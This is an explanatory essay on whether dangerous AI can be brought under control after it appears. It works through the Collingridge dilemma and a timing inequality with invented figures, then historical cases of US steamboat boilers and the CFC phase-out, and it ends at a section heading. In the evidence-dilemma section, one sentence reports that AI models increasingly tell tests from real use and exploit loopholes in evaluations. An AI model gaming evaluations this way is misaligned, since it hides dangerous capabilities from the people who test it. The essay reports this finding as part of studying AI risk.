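# Can dangerous AI be brought under control after it appears? The record of late fixes to technology

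## What a late fix is, and why timing decides whether it works

A late fix, or retrofit, is a safeguard, rule or repair that people add to a technology after it has come into use or after its danger has appeared. Seat belts are an example, since manufacturers sold cars for decades before they fitted belts as standard. Many people hope artificial intelligence (AI) can follow the same order, with companies building the systems first and working out how to contain and control them once dangerous abilities appear. Whether this can work depends largely on time, because people have to notice the danger, agree on a response, build it and spread it before the harm becomes irreversible.

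### Terms

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computers unaided. The first systems to acquire one will usually be frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats them as the most capable subset of foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many applications. Which models count as frontier models changes quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models have long since overtaken both.

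Containment means keeping a technology, or an AI system, within limits that its makers or governments have set. Control is the ability to notice what an AI system is doing, correct it and stop it. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. These overlap in practice, but an operator can contain a badly aligned system for a while, for example by cutting its internet access, and a system that nobody can stop might still happen to be well aligned. The worst case for control is "loss of control", the term that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. More than 100 experts produced the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

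A fix has to reach the whole installed base, meaning every copy, machine or user that already depends on the old version of the technology. With AI, the size of this task depends on where the model runs. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can change it there, and every user gets the changed version. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

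### The hope

The record of older technologies gives real support to the hope that dangerous AI can be brought under control after it appears. Cars, aircraft and medicines all killed people in their early years, and all became far safer as engineers and regulators learned from what went wrong. Mustafa Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, sets out and then disputes the argument that societies have contained powerful technologies before through careful regulation and can do the same with AI. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became head of Microsoft AI.

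Early control may also fail because people don't yet know which harms to prevent. The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) discusses the car in 1908 in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Designers could still have changed almost anything about it, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Nor could anyone have set up a programme to monitor air pollution, because people lacked both the foresight and the means. A committee told to make the car safe in 1908 would probably have spent its money on the wrong things.

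The same may hold for AI. A safeguard against an imagined danger may miss the real one, and a useless rule can stay in force for years. Croy adds that the mistakes that do occur may be rare or trivial, in which case the burden of heavy precautions outweighs their benefit. He thinks it can be reasonable to move ahead on an urgent goal, such as a cure for AIDS, and accept less flexibility. Visible harm can also build political support for safeguards, since people who would never pay for protection against a hypothetical accident will often pay after a real one. These points suggest that a society that waits gathers the information it needs to choose the right safeguard.

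The case for late fixes is persuasive, but it depends on accidents that come early, stay fairly small and leave time for a response. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can study the wreck while regulators ground the rest of the fleet. Much of the doubt about AI is about whether its first serious accidents will meet those conditions.

### The doubt, from Wiener to Suleyman

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised the problem of timing in a December 1959 lecture. *Science* published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener argued against the common belief that people can always step in and redirect a machine because they made it. He cited a checkers program that adjusted its strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of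 play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that the understanding might come too late. A fast machine may finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and criticism after that point cannot prevent anything. He also distinguished the power to act from the information needed to know when to act. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because he gets no signals about the position of his body. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine with a working off switch may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener's everyday example was a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted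 production six months earlier.

Wiener therefore concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too quickly and irrevocably, they should make sure beforehand that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want. In today's terms, this is an argument for getting alignment right before an AI is used.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written a checkers program that learned in this way, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that, apart from an occasional malfunction, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from rules the programmer laid down. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981),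 in comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, still described Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid" and his fears as largely unjustified. But he conceded that computers had gone well beyond what Wiener expected in handling information, and in a draft he supposed that Wiener would have worried far more had he foreseen this.

Events in those first twenty years supported Samuel. But his reply is about whether a machine can have purposes of its own, and Wiener's argument about delay does not depend on that. The owner of the bottle factory still finds out too late, even though the factory has no will and follows its instructions exactly.

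Suleyman extended the doubt from single machines to whole technologies in *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. An excerpt, *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman, 2023), defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. He argues that inventors soon lose control of their inventions. Thomas Edison intended the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, and he was horrified that most buyers wanted it for music.

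Suleyman responds to the precedent of cars and medicines by arguing that regulation is necessary but will not be enough. Regulators write rules for what they can anticipate. Rules do not stop determined criminals or accidents, remove the financial rewards of going ahead, or change each country's fear of falling behind the others. He pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and which had still not become law when he wrote in September 2023. He says that containment is "not, on the face of it, possible", but also that it must be.

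The Strategic Studies Quarterly reviewer of Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* found that the book overstates the threat and offers containment options that Suleyman himself admits are unrealistic. His claim in the Roland Berger interview *AI and society* that technology "has never been contained" is also open to question, because excerpts from his book cite the ban on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. The claim is more plausible for the spread of useful general techniques, such as printing or electricity, than for particular products. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) also argues that people would have to keep containing and aligning a self-improving AI system for as long as it exists, and that every laboratory and government would have to take part. If he is right, a single late fix would have to be followed by many others.

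### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why late fixes are difficult comes from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that the effects exist or are coming and can still change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* gives his most compact wording: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change is expensive, difficult and slow.

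The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology's effects are hard to know early because it is still changing, and they come to light only when people have built it into products, sold it widely and fitted their lives around it. The technology later becomes hard to change because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. This makes a late fix harder, because the technology keeps spreading during the months or years in which people are finding out what is wrong.

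Collingridge still thought control was possible. He gave up on prediction because he thought people who choose among new technologies cannot know all the possible outcomes, and he looked for ways to keep later change cheap. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. By his definition, which Croy quotes, people can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply.

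*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) sets out advice for planners, who should keep several technical options open and favour many small units over a few very large ones. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, they should choose an option with low fixed costs, so that they lose less money if it turns out badly. Collingridge saw long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology. He found such problems in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases. Frontier AI appears to share at least the heavy capital spending and the reliance on specialised infrastructure, given that its developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Collingridge also blamed competition for making technologies harder to correct, because rivals who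 all try to perfect the same design stop exploring alternatives.

Croy's main objection is that nobody can know early on how much the remedy will cost. Monitoring and spare flexibility both cost money. A developer cannot spend everything on finding and correcting errors, so it needs some forecast of how frequent and severe they will be to decide how much to spend. Collingridge had ruled out such forecasts, but Croy replies that the accuracy of predictions is a matter of degree. Someone in 1990 could foresee the consequences of electric cars much more accurately than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the car. Where knowledge is poor, he recommends developing a varied set of designs and making sure that some of them are easy to correct. That is sensible advice for AI too, though it protects less than Collingridge's version would, because designs that are hard to correct are still developed.

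### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a related problem with AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. Collingridge was mainly concerned with the cost of changing an established technology, whereas the evidence dilemma also includes the harm that AI could do while policymakers wait.

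Fast development makes the problem worse. In the year before the second edition came out in February 2026, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the team published an interim update in October 2025 because its members thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability can therefore go unnoticed until the public has the model.

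Besides accidents, Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulation, comparison with past cases and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, as evidence. They want this work to begin early because the first design and policy choices can shape later development, as they did with the internet. Some companies already act on incomplete evidence. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons. The developers did not know whether the danger was real, and some of the restrictions may prove unnecessary, but they did not have to wait for an attack before acting. Even so, Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

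### The timing condition

The arguments so far all turn on delays, and a single inequality can bring them together. A late fix works only if

D + A + B + S < H

where each letter stands for a length of time, in months for example:

- D, noticing: from the moment the danger exists until people who could respond know about it.
- A, agreeing: from then until those people have decided what to do and who must do it.
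- B, building: from the decision until a working fix is ready.
- S, spreading: from the first working fix until it has reached the installed base.
- H, the time available: from the moment the danger exists until the harm can no longer be undone.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company sells an AI system that runs the pumps at water plants. The system has a flaw that lets an outsider take it over. From month 0, 50 plants install it every month. The company's engineers discover the flaw after 6 months. The company, the plants and the regulators then argue for 12 months about who should act, and the repair takes another 6 months to build. By month 24, the faulty version is running at 1,200 plants. New customers now get a sound version, while repair crews fix the old ones at 100 plants a month, finishing in month 36. But in month 28, 8 months before the repairs are finished, another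 developer starts selling a stronger AI model that attackers can use to exploit the flaw and poison the water.

| Measure (invented figures, in months) | D | A | B | S | Sum | H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 28 | 8 late |
| Monitor that reveals the flaw sooner | 2 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 28 | 2 late |
| Stockpiled remedy, mostly ready beforehand | 6 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 28 | 2 late |
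| Monitor and stockpiled remedy | 2 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 28 | 4 to spare |
| Advance agreement on who acts | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 28 | 4 to spare |
| Pause in sales from month 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 27 | 28 | 1 to spare |
| Ten-month pause on the stronger model | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 38 | 2 to spare |

A monitor shortens D, and a stockpiled remedy shortens B. Each saves 4 months directly and another 2 in spreading the repair, because fewer plants have installed the faulty version by the time the repair is ready. With 50 new installations a month and 100 repairs a month, every month of delay before the fix adds half a month to S, a small example of Collingridge's entrenchment. Neither measure is enough alone in this example, since each brings the sum down only to 30 months and the harm comes at 28. An agreement in advance does better, because it takes 8 months off the argument. Some AI developers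 try to shorten A in this way with "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability.

The effect of a pause depends on what people pause. If the company stops selling the system on the day its engineers find the flaw, the installed base stays at 300 plants and S falls to 3 months. If the other developer holds back the stronger model, S stays the same and H grows. Each pause needs its own decision, and that decision has to come in time, since holding back the model does nothing once it is on sale.

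The inequality is a simplification. Real stages overlap, since engineers can start on a repair while the lawyers are still arguing, so adding up the stages overstates the delay. Harm may also arrive in portions. Without any of the measures in the table, the crews would have repaired 400 plants by month 28 and left 800 exposed, and protecting a third of the plants is better than protecting none. Partial protection has no such benefit where a single failure is enough to cause the whole harm and allows no second try. H is the hardest quantity to establish, and people often learn it only after it has run out, so a plan that leaves one month to spare on paper is not safe.

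Some technologies make one of the terms very large. The clearest case is an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone delete the old one, so S may never end. Suleyman's questions for judging how far people can contain a technology suggest other difficulties. He asks whether substitutes are ready, which affects B. A technology that promises a large strategic advantage over other countries will lengthen A, because each government has a reason to hold out. Falling prices and a shift from physical goods to software let a technology spread faster, which enlarges the installed base and may shorten H. If a system operates with little human supervision, D is likely to grow, for the reason Wiener gave in 1960.

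These five quantities apply to each of the cases that follow, from steam boilers to the AI laws of 2026. For the historical cases, most of the figures come from dated records. In the AI cases, some of the periods being measured have not ended, and any value for H is an estimate.

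## Steam boilers in the United States: from explosions to an engineering code

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. If the metal gives way, much of the hot water flashes into steam at once and the boiler explodes. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first deadly explosion on an American boat came on 9 June 1816, when scalding water hit the crew of the *Washington* during a trial run on the Ohio. Congress did not pass an effective safety law for steamboats until 1852, and factory boilers had no national engineering code until 1914.

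### Explosions on the western rivers

Most of the explosions happened on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. Boats there needed light, cheap and powerful engines to work against fast currents in shallow water, so builders fitted high-pressure boilers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical set of up to seven boilers, each about 32 feet long and made of quarter-inch wrought iron. The main shaft drove the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept the fires going to save time. The water could then sink below the flues (the pipes that carried hot gas through the boiler), and the exposed metal would overheat and weaken. This is why boilers usually exploded at or near a landing.

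Crews also had reasons to take risks with pressure. A boat without enough power in a strong current could hit rocks or another boat, and Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, notes that such accidents had drowned many more passengers than explosions had killed. Working pressures rose from 50–125 pounds per square inch in the early boats to more than 200 by the mid-1850s.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died in explosions. David Denault checked newspaper reports against directories of lost ships and arrived at 2,221 deaths for roughly the three decades to 1848. The steamboat captain Thomas Haldeman had counted 2,563 in 1850, and the historian Louis Hunter later estimated 3,270. Some official counts were much too low. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in March 1840 that four explosions had killed 39 people on the western waters in 1839, while Denault's rates,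 multiplied by his estimates of travel, give seven explosions and 74 deaths. Counts differ even for the *Moselle*, which blew up near Cincinnati in 1838. The committee put the dead at 120, and Langlois and colleagues put them at 151. The toll was above 180 if Invention & Technology is right that more than 300 people were aboard and 117 survived.

People proposed sensible remedies early. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended that every boiler have two safety valves, one locked against tampering, and pass a strength test. The council sent the proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but a state's law covered only travel inside its borders.

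### The Franklin Institute experiments

The steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis on 24 February 1830, killing perhaps 60 people. In May the House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. The same month, the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, set up a committee on explosions, which planned to send out questionnaires because it could not afford experiments. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper in August and offered it money. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who supervised the work, asked for about $1,500. Historians generally consider this funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

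Bache's team built a glass boiler 14 inches long, with brass ends, and an iron one three feet long. They fitted both with thermometers and gauges to compare the true water level with the indicated one. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. A second team, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built machines to measure how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

The experiments refuted three popular theories of why boilers exploded. The team found that water in an overheated boiler did not decompose, contrary to the common belief that it split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further, whereas others had thought the water would turn instantly into vapour at enormous pressure. The team also burst a boiler by raising the pressure gradually, which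 Western steamboat men had believed was impossible without a sudden jump in pressure.

Boiler explosions had seemed mysterious, but these results made them an engineering problem. If a slow rise in pressure can burst a boiler, an engineer with a reliable gauge, a working valve and sound plates has a good chance of preventing it. A 1966 article by the historian John G. Burke, quoted in the forum thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reported another practical finding. Gauge cocks, the small taps engineers opened to judge the water level, did not show the true level, while a glass tube was much more reliable if the crew kept it clean. Bache's team also examined fusible plugs, pieces of alloy meant to melt and release steam or sound an alarm when a boiler got too hot. Steam pressure forced some of the metals out of the alloy, which made the plugs less dependable, and Bache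 solved this by enclosing them in a tube.

The Franklin Institute published its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. The Institute recommended regular inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Few people on the rivers read any of this. Outside the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed. It reached a wide audience in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

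### Why the first law failed

The Senate passed a steamboat bill early in 1838, but the House acted only after the *Moselle* exploded on 25 April. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, and the owner called one in and paid him $5 for each inspection. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, the court would presume that an explosion resulted from negligence unless the owner showed otherwise.

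The law had no standard for deciding whether a boiler was sound. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce found that some inspectors had issued certificates without boarding the boat, on the master's word that everything was in order. The law set no penalty for this and gave no one the power to dismiss them. It also did not require a pressure test, the only way to find hidden weaknesses, so inspectors seldom made one. The threat of lawsuits was a weak deterrent, because few people sued and many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

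One clause may have made boats more dangerous by requiring captains to open the safety valve whenever they stopped. This let out steam and lowered the water level in the boiler just when the pumps were idle. The committee saw this problem, but it also attributed explosions partly to foam flashing into steam on contact with overheated vapour. The Institute's experiments had refuted that idea four years before, but publishing the research had not corrected the people drafting the laws.

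The committee proposed a pressure test, two safety valves on every boiler, properly paid inspectors and penalties for false certificates. Congress took another twelve years to enact these measures.

### The 1852 Act and the fall in deaths

The U.S. Congress passed the second Steamboat Act on 30 August 1852, after a series of disasters. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths in seven explosions over the preceding eight months. That figure is doubtful, because Denault's data give only 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, and most of the rest would have had to occur on other waters.

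Inspectors now drew government salaries, and owners paid inspection fees to the customs collector. Before a boiler went into use, and every year afterwards, inspectors had to fill it with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. Congress set 110 pounds per square inch as the highest working pressure for a new high-pressure boiler of standard size. Engineers and pilots needed an annual licence, which inspectors could revoke for negligence. Manufacturers had to stamp their boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Anyone who overloaded a safety valve risked a $200 fine and 18 months in prison, and an inspector who knowingly signed a false certificate could go to prison for six months. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local ones.

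Deaths fell sharply after the law took effect. The table compares the eight years before with the eight years after, using the yearly rates and travel estimates in Langlois and colleagues' study.

| Western rivers | 1845–52 | 1853–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 103 | 47 |
| Deaths from explosions | 1,191 | 578 |
| Travel by passengers and crew (billion miles) | 12.0 | 20.8 |
| Deaths per million miles travelled | 0.099 | 0.028 |

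The law accounts for only part of the improvement. Burke describes an unregulated industry that failed until federal law corrected it. Langlois and colleagues dispute this account because travel had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s. Shortly before 1852, owners also began to adopt glass gauges, stronger wrought-iron boiler heads and the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding the boiler while the boat stood still. In the statistical analysis by Langlois and colleagues, the 1852 Act had a measurable effect but the 1838 Act did not. The effect was not significant when they tested for a break in 1848 or 1850 instead. Their projection of the earlier trend implies about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, nearly three times as many as occurred. The new pumps and gauges may explain some of that difference, because they spread at almost the same time.

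Compliance was uneven. The Act took effect on 1 January 1853 in the main western districts and on 1 March elsewhere. Months later Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that most boats in one district were still not ready and that the inspectors had been too easy on the boats' owners. Bernhardt found that crews commonly ran their engines at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold the pressure to 170. The Treasury also had the Evans safety guard, a warning device based on fusible alloy, installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers resented it as a nuisance that took away control of their machinery, and it apparently worked badly. It had gone out of use by the early 1860s.

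The worst explosion came under the new system, in April 1865, when the passenger steamer *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the toll differ by several hundred, partly because nobody had an accurate list of who was aboard. Congress passed the *Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers* in 1866, but it too was a law about vessels.

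### Boilers on land

Congress could regulate steamboats because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) that Congress had authority over commerce on the country's navigable waters. Factory boilers were a matter for states and cities, which left them to their owners for most of the nineteenth century. Land boilers were also hard to supervise because many were in remote sawmills.

Fressoz reports in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that from 1882 to 1892 about 20 of every 10,000 American boilers exploded each year, compared with about five in Britain and France and two in Germany.

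Fressoz's history of boilers in France and Britain is also a test of the Collingridge dilemma. France set standards for boilers in 1823, when it had about 200 steam engines and had not yet suffered an explosion. Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament took up the question in 1817. Applying a standard to all of them would have been impractical, and exempting the old ones would have been unfair to anyone buying a new one. Regulating early was easier for France, but by the 1880s its boilers exploded about as often as British ones.

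Britain had caught up through insurance. From 1859 companies sold policies against boiler explosions and sent engineers to inspect the boilers they covered, usually five times a year. These engineers examined boilers inside and out and tracked corrosion, whereas French officials visited once a year and looked only at the outside. One insurer charged 17 shillings a year for inspection and only 3 for insurance. In the 1860s about two in 10,000 inspected boilers exploded each year, compared with six in 10,000 of all British boilers. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, so inspection probably explains only part of the difference.

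The Hartford insurance company brought the same idea to the United States in 1867, but Fressoz judges that it attracted too few customers to lower the American rate. Insurers did gain a public role in some places. Philadelphia's chief inspector accepted Hartford's certificates, and in *Bradley and Wife v. Hartford Steam-Boiler Inspection & Ins. Co* (1883), the federal Circuit Court for eastern Pennsylvania held that the company was liable for damages if it inspected negligently and issued a false certificate. This liability gave inspectors a reason to be careful that those working under the 1838 Act had lacked.

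On 20 March 1905 a boiler explosion killed dozens of people at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where more than 400 people worked. The managers had shut down a newer boiler for maintenance and gone back to the old one, according to the New England Historical Society. The boiler tore through the four-storey building, which collapsed and burned with survivors trapped under timber and machinery (City of Brockton, *The Grover Disaster*, 2018).

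Another factory explosion in Massachusetts in 1906 added to the pressure for rules. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), recounts how a five-person Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short document that the state legislature endorsed. The document limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and covered details such as plugs and rivets. ASME had been considering uniform boiler tests since 1885. It produced the first edition of its national Boiler Code in 1914, despite opposition from manufacturers and railway managers.

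The code offered every state the same technical rules, so legislatures no longer had to work out how thick a boiler plate should be. But it had legal force only where a state or city adopted it, and some took a very long time. South Carolina's boiler law was still new in 2005, when the National Board, the boiler inspectors' organisation, ran an article in its bulletin on the law and why it had taken so long.

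### How long the fix took

The five quantities in the timing condition are very different for boats and for factories. The dates for land boilers are more approximate because no single event marks the start of the danger.

| Quantity | Passenger steamboats | Boilers on land |
|---|---|---|
| D, noticing | Almost none; the first deadly explosion happened on a trial run in 1816 | Short; an insurer was inspecting boilers by 1867 |
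| A, agreeing | 36 years, from 1816 to 1852 | About 40 years, from 1867 to the Massachusetts rules |
| B, building | About 7 years of experiments, all within A, then 4 to 6 months until the law took effect | About 7 years, from the Massachusetts rules to the 1914 code |
| S, spreading | Roughly 1 to 4 years | More than 90 years, to the last states |
| H, time available | No limit for society as a whole | No limit for society as a whole |

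The fix spread quickly on the rivers because inspectors examined every passenger boat once a year and new boats with better boilers soon replaced the old ones. The average age of the western fleet was never much above three and a half years.

Nearly all of the delay came from reaching agreement on a law. The Philadelphia panel had proposed the locked valve and the strength test by 1817, and the Franklin Institute had finished its experiments by 1837, but Congress did not pass a law that worked until 1852. From 1838 to 1852, explosions killed about 1,840 people on the western rivers, by Denault's figures. An earlier law would have saved only some of them, but the research needed to write one already existed. More research would not have helped much unless it had also persuaded Congress, which usually acted after a large explosion close to a city.

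The country could withstand this delay because of the kind of harm that boilers do. Explosions were easy to see and to trace to a particular boat, so engineers could study the wreck and newspapers could name the owner. The damage was also local. When the *Knoxville* blew up at New Orleans in December 1850, the explosion wrecked the boats on either side, but boilers elsewhere on the river were no more likely to fail the next day. And the losses were terrible for the victims but never threatened the country as a whole. Passenger travel on the western rivers grew more than sixtyfold between 1825 and 1860, and in the years before the 1852 Act the death rate per mile from explosions was lower than that of American motoring in the 1920s. Congress therefore had time to replace its ineffective 1838 law with a better one 14 years later.

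## The ozone layer: phasing out CFCs after the damage was found

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did their harm out of sight, unlike a boiler that exploded and destroyed a boat. These colourless gases, made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, destroy ozone in the stratosphere, a layer of air that begins some 10 to 15 kilometres up. Ozone there absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Two chemists worked out the danger in 1974, after industry had been selling CFCs for more than forty years. Governments agreed on binding limits in 1987, and the last countries stopped making CFCs for most uses in 2010. The ozone over Antarctica will probably not recover until the 2060s.

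Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs do not burn, have very low toxicity and react with almost nothing, so from the 1930s manufacturers used them to replace the older refrigerants. Manufacturers later used CFCs as propellants in spray cans, blowing agents for plastic foam and solvents for cleaning electronic parts.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

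The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* describes how they circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. The destruction then goes in steps:

1. Air currents carry a CFC molecule into the upper stratosphere, above most of the ozone.
2. Ultraviolet light breaks the molecule apart and releases a chlorine atom.
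3. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, and the reaction frees the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine comes out of step 4 unchanged and can start again at step 3, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

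A faster process destroys ozone over Antarctica. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally bound up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in it. The two compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. The ozone hole therefore opens around September, and its size each year depends heavily on the weather.

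CFC-11, the main foam-blowing gas, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 50 years, and CFC-12, the main refrigerant, about 100. If all emissions stopped today, more than a third of the CFC-11 now in the air and about 60 per cent of the CFC-12 would still be there in 50 years. Emissions also continue after production of CFCs ends, because old refrigerators and insulating foam keep leaking them.

### From a prediction to a treaty

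Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning about CFCs in *Nature* in June 1974. Industry was then making about 0.8 million tonnes of the two main CFCs a year. Molina and Rowland could find no process that removed the gases in the lower atmosphere, so they concluded that the gases must reach the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Molina told *Nature* in 1997 that many of the years after the warning had been frustrating, according to the Slovenian news feature *Okoljski uspeh*.

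Spray cans were the easiest use to give up, since hydrocarbon propellants and simple pumps could do the same job. The manufacturer S. C. Johnson dropped CFC propellants in 1975, and Oregon passed a ban that year. The US government banned most CFC aerosols from late 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. The European Community agreed to only a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. None of these measures covered refrigeration, foam or solvents, where CFC use kept growing, and by 1987 world output of the two main CFCs was back near its 1974 level.

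The producers fought further limits. DuPont, the largest, had promised in 1974 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, but it maintained for years that the evidence fell short. In 1980 producers and users founded a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Around then, DuPont wound down its search for substitutes, which would have cost more than CFCs and had no market without regulation.

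The science also seemed to be moving in the industry's favour. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984, after chemists had revised several reaction rates, its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent. The models behind these figures left out the reactions on polar clouds, and none of them predicted an ozone hole.

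Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in *Nature* in May 1985. Their instrument at Halley, on the Antarctic coast, had measured ozone since the 1950s. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. (A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the processing software flagged the lowest as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were slower to publish. Their maps then showed that the thinning covered the whole continent. NASA's figures for the lowest ozone level in the hole fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

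Governments had signed the Vienna Convention, a general agreement to protect the ozone layer, two months before Farman's paper appeared, but it set no limits on CFCs. In the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their use and production of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and to halve them by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten more years.

When delegates signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and some suspected that changes in air circulation or in the Sun were responsible. Research aircraft flying from Chile that month found high levels of chlorine monoxide exactly where ozone was low, but the team did not announce this until two weeks after the signing. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts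 in CFCs. Eleven days later, an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern latitudes, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### How governments tightened the treaty

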